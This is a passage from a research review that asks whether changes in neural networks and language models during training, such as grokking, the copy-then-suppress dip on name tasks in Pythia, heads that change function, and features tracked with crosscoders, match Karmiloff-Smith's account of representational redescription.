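where *B* is the batch size, η the size of the training step, and τ₀ and *c* are constants. Smaller batches and larger steps make the updates noisier, so the network escapes sooner. With very little training data, the same trap produced a gap between training and test error that closed suddenly, although a linear network couldn't have memorised those examples. But noise between batches can't be necessary for grokking, because Nanda and colleagues used every training example at every step.

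Noise can also change a network's hidden code while its performance stays the same, as Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023) showed in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*. In simulations of such drift, *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) found that a decoder fitted to the original code soon stopped working. It is therefore common for the code to change after a network has mastered its task, and most of that change could be drift.

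None of these causes closely resembles the drive Karmiloff-Smith had in mind. Without weight decay or noise, the weights stop changing once no error is left to correct. A mechanical cause doesn't rule out redescription, since a child's brain must also change by some physical process. The more important difference is that neither the loss nor weight decay favours a code for being usable by other processes, unless the training includes tasks that require such a code.

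### How grokking does on the five criteria

Grokking doesn't meet all five criteria in any of these experiments. The verdicts below are inferences from the results, because none of the researchers set out to test for redescription.

| Criterion | Modular arithmetic | Odd or even strings | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Met if fitting the training data is mastery | Met on the same condition | Met on the same condition |
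| Source | Not shown | Met during training, but not when the network runs | Partly met, since the circuit uses memorised facts |
| Format | New code, but new knowledge too | Fewer states, and new knowledge too | No new format shown |
| Retention | Not met | Not met | Met for the facts |
| Access | Not tested | Not tested | Partly met |

If mastery includes success on new examples, as it does for children, then grokking is how the network reaches mastery, and the timing condition requires redescription to come after grokking. The shortest-path network kept changing after it could handle new graphs, but its circuit only got smaller.

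Format raises a similar problem, because redescription is supposed to recode what the learner already knows. Placing numbers on a circle is certainly a new way to encode them, but Nanda and colleagues' network could also do sums it had never memorised.

Nanda and colleagues' excluded loss, which measures how the network performs without the general solution, is a nearly exact test of retention. Excluded loss rose as the general circuit formed, so the memorised solution could no longer solve the task by itself. Cleanup then removed most of what was left, which violates retention. Weight decay isn't the only cause of this kind of forgetting, because states can merge without it. Semi-grokked networks seem to keep both circuits, but they mix the two in their answers, whereas a child, on Karmiloff-Smith's account, can still run the old procedure separately.

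Access is the hardest criterion to judge from arithmetic, because Nanda and colleagues' network had only one task, so no other task could have used its circle of numbers. In the shortest-path study, a network learned two tasks: finding distances and deciding which points a path could reach. It decided whether a point was reachable by checking whether its internal value for distance was small enough, so both tasks used the same code. But the network learned the tasks together, so the experiment can't show that the code became available to the second task only after the network had mastered the first.

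## Do language models reorganise their circuits as they train?

A network that groks learns one small task from the same examples, over and over, while a language model learns many skills at once and its overall loss usually falls smoothly. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Kangaslahti and colleagues, who split the loss by type of example and found sudden breakthroughs in particular skills that the smooth overall curve had hidden. A skill can also get worse while the model as a whole improves, and one such case looks a lot like the dip in children's U-shaped curves.

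### Choosing the wrong name

The next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should be "Mary". Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied how models learn this, using Pythia, a family of language models each with 154 released checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they counted how often the model scored the right name higher than the repeated name. They also recorded the *logit difference*, the right name's score minus the repeated name's score.

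Guessing would give the right name half the time. Pythia models start near that level, fall well below it and then recover to almost perfect accuracy. Accuracy is lowest within the first 3,000 of 143,000 training steps. In the model with 160 million weights (160M), it fell to 31.7%. Meanwhile, the model's loss on a fixed sample of ordinary text kept falling, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000. Accuracy also dipped in nine more 160M models with different random seeds, starting weights or data orders, to 27.7% on average.

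The preference for the wrong name is weaker than these accuracies suggest. When its accuracy was lowest, the 160M model gave "John" a probability of about 2.4% and "Mary" about 1.2%. On almost 99% of prompts, its most likely next word was neither name.

To find the source of the problem, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the model's activations at the second "John" in a few early layers. The new activations came either from a sentence with a different name in that position or from random numbers of the same overall size. The table gives the average logit difference for the 160M model.

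| Checkpoint | Unchanged | Activations from another sentence | Random activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | −0.753 | +0.200 | +0.167 |
| End of training | +3.790 | −0.333 | −0.336 |

The model's computation at the second "John" therefore hurts its performance at the floor and helps it later. Replacing the activations there with random numbers works about as well as replacing them with another sentence's activations, so the early improvement must come from destroying information rather than supplying another name. The effect didn't change direction at any of the other three positions tested.

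### Early copying and late suppression

Part of the harm comes from attention heads that copy the repeated name to the output. Dahiya and Blondin selected 21 of the 160M model's 144 heads using one set of prompts, then tested them on another. They replaced the output of each selected head at the last word with its average over sentences with no repeated name. This raised the logit difference at the floor by 0.804. The same procedure raised it by 0.285 in the 410M model and 0.381 in the 1B model.

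They also assembled 200 comparison sets from heads with similar attention and output. On a shared set of prompts, replacing the chosen heads raised the logit difference by 1.092, while no comparison set raised it by more than 0.056. The result was much less clear in a 160M model they trained themselves, where the best comparison set did almost as well as the chosen one.

To check that the heads were copying names, the researchers changed only what the heads read at the first "John", substituting a different name. The score for the repeated name fell by about 2.0 and the score for the substitute rose by about 2.3, so the heads pass on whichever name they read.

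By the end of training, another head attends to the second "John" and lowers the repeated name's score. Dahiya and Blondin found this head by disabling each head of the finished model in turn, then traced it back through the checkpoints. In the 160M model, the head directs less than 1% of its attention from the last word to the second "John" at the floor, 85% after another 1,000 steps, and 93% by the end of training.

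They then copied the finished head's weights into the floor checkpoint and left the rest of the model unchanged.

| Model | Logit difference at floor | With the transplanted head | At end of training | Share of gap closed | Accuracy after transplant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | −0.753 | +0.849 | +3.790 | 35.3% | 68.7% |
| 410M | −0.702 | +1.876 | +3.093 | 67.9% | 89.3% |
| 1B | −0.543 | +0.984 | +3.226 | 40.5% | 81.0% |

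For the 160M model, the transplant closed 1.602 points (35.3%) of the 4.543-point gap between the floor and the end of training. Transplanting eight randomly chosen heads never closed more than 10.7% of the gap.

The head seems to learn a different computation later in training rather than just strengthen its early one, since multiplying its output by 16 at the floor raised the 160M model's accuracy only to 36.3%. The head is also only part of the solution, since the finished model still gets 78% right with it disabled.

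### Is this the children's dip?

The main difference is that the youngest children in the block experiment could balance a block before they developed the theory that made them worse at it, whereas Pythia starts at chance. Pythia's curve has the dip and recovery of a U but lacks the early success, so it fails the timing criterion.

The recovery looks more like adding a missing part than recoding an old representation. The suppressing head does almost nothing useful at the floor, and giving it its later weights restores much of the behaviour. But the head also depends partly on the first layer's feed-forward block (the units that follow attention). When Dahiya and Blondin replaced that block's output with its output for a sentence without a repeated name, the suppressing head in the finished 160M model directed only 68% of its attention to the second "John". The same replacement improved the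 model's answers at the floor, so the block was already responding to repetition before the suppressing head could use that response.

This is close to Abrahamsen's account of Paloma, in which a new process learns to use a representation that already existed. Dahiya and Blondin didn't test whether the code for repetition changed format between the floor and the end of training, so some recoding could have happened too. The copying heads also stay in the model. In the released 160M model, they later become helpful, presumably because other parts of the model have changed.

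The mix of training data may be enough to explain the dip. Dahiya and Blondin trained small transformers on sequences of three symbols. In 90–98% of the examples, the right answer was the last symbol. In the rest, the first and last symbols matched and the right answer was the middle one. All ten networks did worse than chance on these exceptions before they learned them. This resembles a child saying "thinked" because most verbs take "-ed", although the child, unlike the networks, used the correct form "thought" first.

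The dip also depends on how often the exception comes up. The researchers trained much larger models on encyclopaedia text and replaced some of it with sentences like the one about Mary and John. With 5% or 15% of these sentences, the models dipped below chance and recovered to about 90% accuracy on names that had never appeared in such sentences. With 30% there was no dip, but accuracy on those names ended at only 76%. This would be expected if the dip were a necessary step towards a more flexible representation, but the higher share of task sentences could have both prevented the dip and lowered the accuracy.

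The pattern doesn't hold for every skill. When a prompt stated two facts and asked again about the first, accuracy fell from 57% to 8%, then rose to 92%. On a task about which of two years is later, the 410M model was already above chance at the early checkpoint, but its representation of the starting year still went from harmful to helpful. There was no reversal on subject–verb agreement. Dahiya and Blondin don't know why ordinary pretraining produces copying before suppression.

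### Heads that change jobs

An *induction head* continues a pattern that has appeared earlier in the text. After A B C A B, it locates the C that followed the earlier B and raises the score for C as the next token (a word or piece of a word). It depends on a head in an earlier layer that records, at each position, which token came just before. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known study of how these heads form, by Olsson and colleagues (2022). In that study, the heads appeared within a narrow window, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. At the same time, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, and the loss showed a small bump.

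Induction heads are an obvious explanation for *in-context learning*, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested this by comparing induction heads with *function-vector heads* in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. The output of a function-vector head encodes the task, such as giving the opposite of a word. If researchers add this output to the model's activations on a prompt without examples, the model will do the task.

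Disabling the function-vector heads did much more damage to in-context learning than disabling the induction heads. In models with over a billion weights, disabling induction heads that weren't also strong function-vector heads did about as much damage as disabling heads at random. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads and changed during training, while no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction, the simpler mechanism, helps the model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

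This change resembles a move from level I to E1 more than any other language model change covered here. A head that could only continue a repeated sequence learns to produce a compact code for a task, which other parts of the model can use. But the code for a task doesn't hold the same information as the token an induction head copies, so the head may have learned something new instead of recoding what it knew. To show that the new mechanism came from the old one, researchers would have to stop a head from becoming an induction head and see whether it could still learn to encode tasks.

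### In-context learning that fades

A model can also lose an ability it has learned. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to label images of handwritten characters. Each example consisted of eight labelled images and a ninth to label. Some of the eight always showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could find a matching image and copy its label. It could instead memorise the labels, because each character kept the same one throughout training.

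The researchers tested for copying by relabelling the characters 0 or 1 at random, which made memorised labels useless. Accuracy on this test rose and later fell, although the training loss kept falling and the network still got the training examples right. An earlier study with the same settings had missed the decline because it stopped after 500,000 steps, before accuracy had peaked, while most of the new runs lasted 50 million. Making the network deeper didn't prevent the decline, but a penalty on large weights seemed to. The researchers call the decline the opposite of grokking, because the network moves from a more general solution to a less general one.

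*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on two-layer networks, found that the final solution was a hybrid. The network had memorised which label went with which character, but it could use this knowledge only when the right label was somewhere in the prompt. To see which layer had changed, the researchers gave earlier checkpoints the second layer from the end of training. Checkpoints from after an initial period of training behaved much as before, so the second layer had hardly changed since then. The heads in the first layer had changed. At first they attended to the previous position, which let the second layer match each label to its image. Later they attended to their own position, and the second layer picked out the memorised label.

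This is a clear case of reorganisation, and it happens after the network has mastered its training task, but it is a poor match for redescription. The network reuses part of the old circuit but loses the procedure that the circuit carried out, and it can no longer handle new labels. A child who has redescribed a skill should be able to do more with it.

Even the rise and fall doesn't prove that representations changed. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, found the same pattern in kernel machines, which predict by comparing a new input with the training examples. They use a fixed measure of similarity, so they can't develop new features. Each prompt contained some points from a straight-line relationship, and the system had to predict another point. With more training data, the systems first learned the average of the training relationships,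 then handled new relationships well, and finally relied on the ones they had memorised.

Turnbull and Simon explain this by writing the memorised solution as a sum of simple and complex terms. The system first learns the simple terms, which alone come close to the general solution. It then learns the complex terms, which pull its answers towards the relationships in the training data. As the theory predicted, changing the training relationships to remove the statistics behind the complex terms substantially delayed memorisation in transformers. The theory doesn't rule out circuit changes in transformers, which Singh and colleagues observed directly, but it shows that a fading ability is weak evidence for them. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) summarises another explanation, in which copying from the prompt is more accurate while a class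 is rare, and memory becomes more accurate once the network has seen enough examples of that class.

It isn't clear that in-context learning fades in ordinary language models. One common measure of it is how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports that a measure of this kind got worse during pretraining, even as the models got better at learning tasks from examples. The measure got worse because the models' predictions improved more early in a text than later on.

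### Finding stages in the loss landscape

All these studies began with a behaviour or a type of head that the researchers already had in mind. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, looked for stages without choosing a skill first. They measured how many small changes to a network's weights leave its loss almost the same. If *V*(ε) is the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum, then for small ε, leaving out a logarithmic factor,

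*V*(ε) ≈ *c*ε^λ,

where *c* is a constant and λ is the *local learning coefficient*. A lower λ means that the network has more freedom to change its weights without harm. For example, suppose a network has a single weight *w*. If its loss is *w*², the weight has to stay within 0.01 of zero to keep the loss below 0.0001, and λ is 1/2. If its loss is *w*⁴, the weight can move as far as 0.1, and λ is 1/4.

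Hoogland and colleagues estimated λ throughout the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights. They divided training into five stages, placing a boundary at each point where the estimate levelled off. The model first learned which token tends to follow which, then common longer sequences. After that it formed heads that attend to the previous token, and then induction heads. Training from different random starts gave similar stages.

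Barez and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly matched changes in λ to events they already knew about, and haven't yet used λ to predict one. A sharp stage also doesn't require a sudden change in any one component. In one controlled study that Barez and colleagues describe, many heads gradually became more like induction heads, and their combined effect produced the jump in performance.

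### Stages without redescription

Plain gradient descent can produce abrupt stages in a network far simpler than a transformer. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018), the network has two layers of weights and only multiplies and adds, so its output is

*ŷ* = *W*₂*W*₁*x*.

It learns which properties go with which items. The training data can be written as a sum of patterns, each linking a group of items to a group of properties with some strength *s*. If the weights start out small and learning is slow, the network's version of each pattern grows as

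*a*(*t*) = *s*e^(2*st*/τ) / (e^(2*st*/τ) − 1 + *s*/*a*₀),

where *a*₀ is its starting size and τ sets the timescale. This curve stays flat for a while, rises steeply and levels off at *s*. A pattern that starts at a small size ε gets to within ε of its full strength after a time of about

*t* ≈ (τ/*s*) ln(*s*/ε).

Learning time is therefore proportional to 1/*s*, apart from the logarithm.

Suppose the network has to learn that canaries and salmon both move, but only canaries fly. If true is 1 and false is 0, these four facts break down into two patterns, with strengths of 1.618 and 0.618. The stronger pattern links both animals to both properties, and the weaker one corrects it, mainly by lowering "flies" for the salmon. If both patterns start at a strength of 0.001, the network takes about 4.6τ to learn the stronger one and 10.4τ to learn the weaker one.

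| Time (in units of τ) | Stronger pattern | Weaker pattern | Output for "salmon fly" | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 1.70 |
| 4 | 1.61 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 1.62 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 1.62 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1.62 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The network's answer about salmon starts out right, gets worse and then recovers, while its total error falls throughout. Pythia's accuracy on names similarly dipped and recovered while its overall loss fell. As with Pythia, the good start doesn't show skill, because an untrained network outputs almost zero for everything. Saxe and colleagues compare these temporary mistakes with children's false beliefs, such as the belief that worms have bones. With only one layer of weights, the network would learn both patterns at nearly the same time and never make the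 mistake.

This network adds a new distinction to its hidden layer and leaves the old one as it was, so nothing gets redescribed. The formula for each pattern contains only that pattern's own strength and starting size, so the weaker pattern would appear at exactly the same time without the stronger one. We should therefore expect stages, sudden jumps and even a temporary dip from ordinary learning, and none of them is evidence that a network has made one representation out of another.

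Transformers are more complicated, because their circuits can depend on one another. Olsson and colleagues changed the attention calculation so that it always supplied the information that previous-token heads normally learn to provide. Deeper models then improved at in-context learning earlier, and one-layer models, which normally never acquire this kind of in-context learning, acquired it too. An induction head needs the earlier stage only for its record of previous tokens, which it uses without having to turn it into a different code.

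## Do features take on a more explicit format during pretraining?

A circuit can change while the codes it reads stay the same. In Pythia, for example, the suppressing head learned to use a repetition signal that an earlier block already supplied. To find recoding, researchers have to track the features themselves. In recoding, a model might first store the plurality of "women", "people" and "students" separately, and later represent plurality as a single direction that other layers can read.

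### Matching features between checkpoints

Researchers can't match feature 500 at one checkpoint to feature 500 at another, because a sparse autoencoder normally starts from random weights and its features come out in an arbitrary order. Barez and colleagues also list duplicated features, split features and features that vary with the random seed among the method's known problems. Comparing feature directions doesn't solve the matching problem, because a model can rotate a representation without changing the information in it.

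A *crosscoder* avoids the numbering problem by describing all the checkpoints with one list of features. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 Pythia checkpoints at once. If *a*ₜ(*x*) stands for the activations of checkpoint *t* at one position in a text, the crosscoder combines all the checkpoints into a shared set of feature activations,

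*f*(*x*) = σ(Σₜ *E*ₜ*a*ₜ(*x*) + *b*),

where *E*ₜ is the encoder for checkpoint *t* and σ sets weak values to zero. Each checkpoint also has its own decoder *D*ₜ, which tries to rebuild that checkpoint's activations from the shared features:

*â*ₜ(*x*) = *D*ₜ*f*(*x*) + *c*ₜ.

Training minimises

*L*(*x*) = Σₜ ‖*a*ₜ(*x*) − *â*ₜ(*x*)‖² + λ Σₜ Σᵢ Ω(*f*ᵢ(*x*)‖*d*ₜᵢ‖).

The first term is the reconstruction error. In the second, *d*ₜᵢ is the column of *D*ₜ for feature *i*, which gives the feature's direction at checkpoint *t*. Its length ‖*d*ₜᵢ‖ is the *decoder norm*. The function Ω penalises active features, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If a feature is absent at a checkpoint, a large decoder norm there would increase both terms, so training shrinks the norm almost to zero.

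The table follows an invented feature in a model with two units. The cosine is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.

| Checkpoint | Decoder | Norm | Cosine with previous direction | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 0 | – | Not yet present |
| 2 | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | – | Birth |
| 3 | (−0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0 | Rotation |
| 4 | (−0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 1 | Fading |
| 5 | (0, 0) | 0 | – | Death |

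The norm shows the birth and death but misses the rotation, so researchers have to track directions too.

A drawback of sharing the activations is that the crosscoder assumes a feature responds to much the same inputs wherever it exists. If a feature for "cat" gradually started responding to "dog" and "horse" as well, the crosscoder would probably show one feature disappearing and another appearing, so a gradual change from a word to a concept would look like a replacement.

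In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) instead trained one autoencoder per checkpoint, starting each from the previous one's weights. This lets a feature keep the same number across checkpoints even if its meaning changes. But an autoencoder can also reuse a number for something unrelated, so an apparent change in meaning may come from the autoencoder rather than the model.

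A third method is to train the autoencoders independently and match their features afterwards. *Features have life history. And we should care* (Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues, 2026) paired features whose activity on the same 20,000 tokens correlated at 0.5 or higher. This method cannot track a feature whose activity changes a lot between checkpoints.

### Features that keep turning

Ge and colleagues studied a middle layer in each of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights. Some features existed before training, dropped sharply around step 128, recovered and then slowly faded. Most others began to form around step 1,000. Most of these new features lasted for nearly all of the remaining training, since they were present at over 60% of the 32 checkpoints and only 21 checkpoints come from step 1,000 or later.

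The features' directions before and after step 1,000 were almost at right angles. This is weak evidence of recoding, because most of the new features barely existed before then, and the direction of a decoder vector with almost no length may be little more than noise. The slower rotation that continued to the end of training is better evidence of change. Xu and colleagues likewise found in Pythia-410M that directions kept moving after the features' meanings had settled.

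Stecher and colleagues tested whether these later directions matter. They followed about 50 long-lived features in each of two Pythia models. By step 1,000, the features already responded to much the same tokens as at the end of training, but their directions had barely begun to approach their final ones. The researchers then put the step-1,000 directions into the finished models without changing the models' own weights.

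| Model | Rise in loss with old directions | Rise in loss with features removed |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.61 | 0.52 |

Restoring the old directions did about as much damage as removing the features altogether, so the finished model depends on the new ones. This doesn't show that the new directions are more explicit, because restoring the old ones would also break a network that had only rotated its code, and a random direction might do just as much harm. Training the same small add-on on the features at each checkpoint, as in the access test, would be more informative.

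Most of the increase in loss also came from features that have little to do with concepts. In the 160M model, Stecher and colleagues removed the 19 long-lived features that were hardest to interpret, many of which responded to broken characters and fragments of text. The loss rose by 0.91, with a wide margin of error. Removing the 32 more interpretable features raised the loss by only 0.001.

### From words to concepts

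Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025), in *How LLMs Learn*, trained separate autoencoders on six checkpoints of a model that reads Japanese and English. They compared the mix of features at each checkpoint rather than matching individual features across checkpoints. At step 100, features responded to seemingly random fragments. By step 10,000, many responded to a single word in one language, such as "known" or 設備 ("equipment"). At the end of training, more features responded to concepts, including one that was active wherever a text defined a term, in either language.

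The share of features that were active in both languages started high, fell and rose again. These shared features responded to unrelated tokens early in training and to related meanings later. As with children's U-shaped curves, the underlying representations differed even though the early and late shares were similar.

There is less evidence for the move from words to concepts, because Inaba and colleagues labelled only 100 of the 32,768 features at each checkpoint, by hand. They also point out that an autoencoder with too few features merges separate concepts, while one with too many splits a single concept. Their autoencoder had the same number of features at every checkpoint, so if the model encoded more and more distinctions, the autoencoder may have had to merge more of them, which would make its features look more general.

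Xu and colleagues found features for single words even before training, so the model can't have learned them. Each word enters the network as its own list of numbers, and a network with random weights preserves enough of that list for an autoencoder to identify the word. The early word features therefore partly reflect the format of the input rather than a first stage of knowledge that the model later recoded.

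Features for concepts took longer to form than features for words. One concept feature responded to both "authentication" and "getRole()", a piece of computer code. Xu and colleagues took the 25 inputs that activated each feature most strongly in the finished model. At every checkpoint, they measured how similar the model's activations on those inputs were to one another, then subtracted the same measure for random inputs. The resulting score was high from the start for most word features and rose gradually for concept features. Like Nanda and colleagues' progress measures, this score depends on the finished model, so it could miss representations that existed only temporarily during training.

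Ge and colleagues had a language model rate the complexity of 100 features from 1 to 5. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.309, so complexity accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in timing. The order was clearer for particular types of feature. Features that respond to the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, while features involved in induction mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

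Stecher and colleagues seem to describe the opposite order, from general to specific. In Pythia-160M, 43% of the features that were most broadly active at step 1,000 survived to the end of training, compared with 0.6% of the least broadly active. Many later features responded to subsets of the tokens that early features responded to. The two orders are compatible because a broadly active feature isn't necessarily abstract. For example, a feature that detects broken characters can be active in many places without representing a concept.

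### From separate nouns to plural nouns

The closest match to redescription comes from Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*. They trained crosscoders on pairs and triplets of checkpoints from three models with about a billion weights each. They then estimated how much each feature helped the model to choose a verb that agreed with its subject. A feature's effect, IE, is how much the wrong verb would gain on the right one if the feature were silenced. Its relative effect at checkpoint *t* is

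RelIEₜ = |IEₜ| / Σₛ |IEₛ|,

where the sum runs over all the checkpoints in the comparison. A feature that matters at only one checkpoint scores 1 there and 0 at the others.

| What the Pythia feature responds to | After 1 billion tokens | After 4 billion | After 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "-ists", as in "elitists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
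| Nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Pythia trains on about 2 million tokens per step, so the first two checkpoints are at about steps 500 and 2,000. Between them, a feature for plural nouns such as "people", "students" and "bloggers" became important, while some features for particular words and endings lost influence. This resembles the earlier example of a layer that gains a unit for green in general.

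If the format had changed, a probe trained on some plural nouns should work on others only at the later checkpoint. Researchers would also have to show that the early model already chose plural verbs for those other nouns. Otherwise, the model might simply have learned between checkpoints that those nouns are plural.

The evidence on timing is mixed. Pythia's accuracy on agreement rose from near chance at 128 million tokens to above 90% at 4 billion, then stayed stable. The feature for plural nouns became important while the model was still learning the task, but the features for prepositions and nouns formed from verbs mostly did so after accuracy had levelled off. These later features fit Karmiloff-Smith's timing better. But the model was still learning to predict other kinds of text, so it may have developed these features for that purpose and only later used them for agreement.

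### Replaced, reused or kept?

An abstract feature might replace the features for individual words, exist alongside them or take its input from them. Most of the features that Ge and colleagues studied lasted once they had formed, which suggests that old and new features often coexist. But a feature's importance can change. To follow "The teachers near the desk" with "are", a model has to match the verb to "teachers" and ignore "desk". Pythia-160M developed features for plural nouns first and features for the end of phrases like "near the desk" later. Three different features contributed most to the answer at different points in training. Two of them marked the end of such phrases, one more accurately than the other. An improvement in accuracy means that the model had learned something new, not just re-encoded the same information.

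Bayazit and colleagues report that in BLOOM, a multilingual model, features for single languages merged into features that work across languages. Their examples only partly support this. One feature for relative pronouns, such as English "who" and Spanish "que", worked in five languages and had similar effects at all three checkpoints (0.35, 0.32 and 0.32), so at least some shared features existed early on. Between the last two checkpoints, the most important features for agreement did overlap more across languages, especially languages written in the Latin alphabet, although accuracy hardly changed. Most of Hindi's overlap with other languages involved punctuation and brackets.

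Even a clear merger wouldn't show that the new feature was made from the old ones. The crosscoders in both studies covered one layer at a time, and features in the same layer can't feed into one another while the model processes a single token. To test whether the new feature came from the word features and whether the model kept them, researchers would have to look for the word features in an earlier layer.

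Stecher and colleagues compared layers, and by the end of training they could connect 64% of active features in the 160M model to the long-lived ones. But they inferred these connections from features being active together, which can happen because one feeds the other or because both respond to the same text.

### Was the information already there?

Many features become easier to read from the activations. Ge and colleagues trained linear probes at each checkpoint to predict when a feature would be active. The probes' error fell as the feature's decoder norm grew, with an average correlation of −0.867, so a feature that emerges during training becomes easier to decode linearly.

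Suppose that at step 500 a linear probe can't detect whether the subject of a sentence is plural, but at step 5,000 it can. The model may have learned something new, or it may have recoded information it already had. If a slightly more powerful probe succeeded at step 500, that would show the information was already there in a form the linear probe couldn't read. But a very powerful probe could work out the answer from the words alone, using grammar the model hadn't learned. Researchers would therefore have to limit the probe's power and check that the early model was already using the information.

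By Kirsh's standard, almost any useful new feature makes something more explicit, because it saves later layers some computation. For example, the words in the sentence already determined whether its subject was plural, and the model learned to compute this and represent it along one direction. That makes information in the input more explicit, whereas redescription would make the model's own knowledge more explicit. None of these results clearly distinguishes between the two.

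### Could the training data explain the order?

A model gets more training on common patterns, so it should usually learn them first. Ge and colleagues found that Pythia quickly learned how often single tokens and pairs of tokens occur, before most of its new features had formed. Saxe and colleagues' simple network also learned the strongest patterns in its data first, without recoding anything.

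Frequency can't be the whole explanation, because a feature for a concept covers many words, so it should be active more often than a feature for any one of them. Some patterns also depend on others. Induction heads rely on information about previous tokens, so induction features should appear later than previous-token features even if both patterns were equally common. To measure the effect of frequency, researchers could compare word and concept features that are active equally often, or train models on texts where a concept is more or less common.

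A broader measure of the model's geometry also changes in stages. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured how many directions a model's activations effectively use. Their measure, RankMe, uses the same shares of variation, *q*ᵢ, as the entropy that Truong and colleagues tracked during grokking:

RankMe = exp(−Σᵢ *q*ᵢ ln *q*ᵢ).

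If four directions each have an equal share of the variation, RankMe is 4. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, it is about 1.2.

In Pythia and OLMo, another family of models with public checkpoints, RankMe fell quickly at the start of training, then rose two- to threefold and later fell again. While RankMe was rising, Pythia's predictions increasingly matched those of a system that looks up the longest matching phrase in the training data, and this match peaked towards the end of the rise. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, came during the later fall.

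Li and colleagues reproduced all three phases in a small linear model that had no concepts to form, so the compression need not mean that a model is reducing many separate facts to a few general ideas. The phases required only that some classes be more common than others and that the model have fewer internal dimensions than classes. Removing either condition eliminated the compression. The model separated the common classes first and the rare ones later, partly by reusing directions that were already strong.

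Compression also need not concentrate the useful information in the strongest few directions. When Li and colleagues kept only the top ten directions in Pythia-1B, its accuracy on multiple-choice science questions fell from 83.8% to 22.5%. When they removed only those ten, it scored 84.9%.

Compression also doesn't reliably make a model more flexible. Li and colleagues found that post-training an 8-billion-weight model with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers reduced its RankMe. The model then solved more maths problems than before when it had 16 attempts at each, but fewer when it had 256, which suggests that it was trying a narrower range of solutions.

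## Does an interpretability finding from one checkpoint hold at another?

Most interpretability research on language models examines a single checkpoint, usually the one at the end of pretraining, but developers then fine-tune their models and release new versions. Some kinds of findings remain true much longer than others as a model changes. For the earlier sentence in which John gives a drink to Mary, a researcher might report that a model can pick "Mary" (a capability), that it does so by spotting the repeated name and avoiding it (an algorithm), that head 6 in layer 4 copies the right name to the output (a component), or that a probe can read the repeated name from a direction in the activations (a readout).

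### The same algorithm in different heads

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, studied four tasks throughout the pretraining of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. Besides the task with Mary and John, the models had to choose a pronoun that fits a person's name, complete a span of years with a year later than the first, and match a verb to its subject. At each checkpoint, the researchers estimated how much corrupting each connection between components would hurt performance. They then looked for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

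Apart from the early dip below chance on names, models rarely got much worse at a task once they had started to learn it. Only the smallest model showed a marked decline, on verbs.

Individual heads were less consistent across checkpoints. In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 began copying the right name after about 4 billion tokens of training and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. The model's main "successor" head raises the score of the next item in a series, such as Friday after Thursday. It weakened towards the end of training, while another head took over its function. Performance on the tasks stayed stable despite these changes.

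To see whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues first worked out how the finished model handles the names. Some heads detect the repeated name. Others use that information to steer the name-copying heads away from it. The name-copying heads then raise the right name's score, while a further group lowers the score of the repeated one. For each step, the researchers calculated

importance = (effect of disabling the heads in that step) / (effect of disabling everything that could play that role).

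If disabling all the heads that feed into the name-copying heads lowers the logit difference by 4 points, and disabling only the ones that steer them lowers it by 3, the steering step scores 75%. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion weights, scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the names. The scores didn't shift sharply when heads changed function.

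This test is somewhat biased towards finding stability. The researchers took the algorithm from the end of training and tested only checkpoints where every type of head was already part of the circuit, so they could have missed a different, earlier algorithm. A score of 50% also leaves plenty of room for the model to reach the answer in other ways. The test covered only four simple tasks in one family of models, and Tigges and colleagues think it very possible that the results would differ on harder tasks, which allow more solutions.

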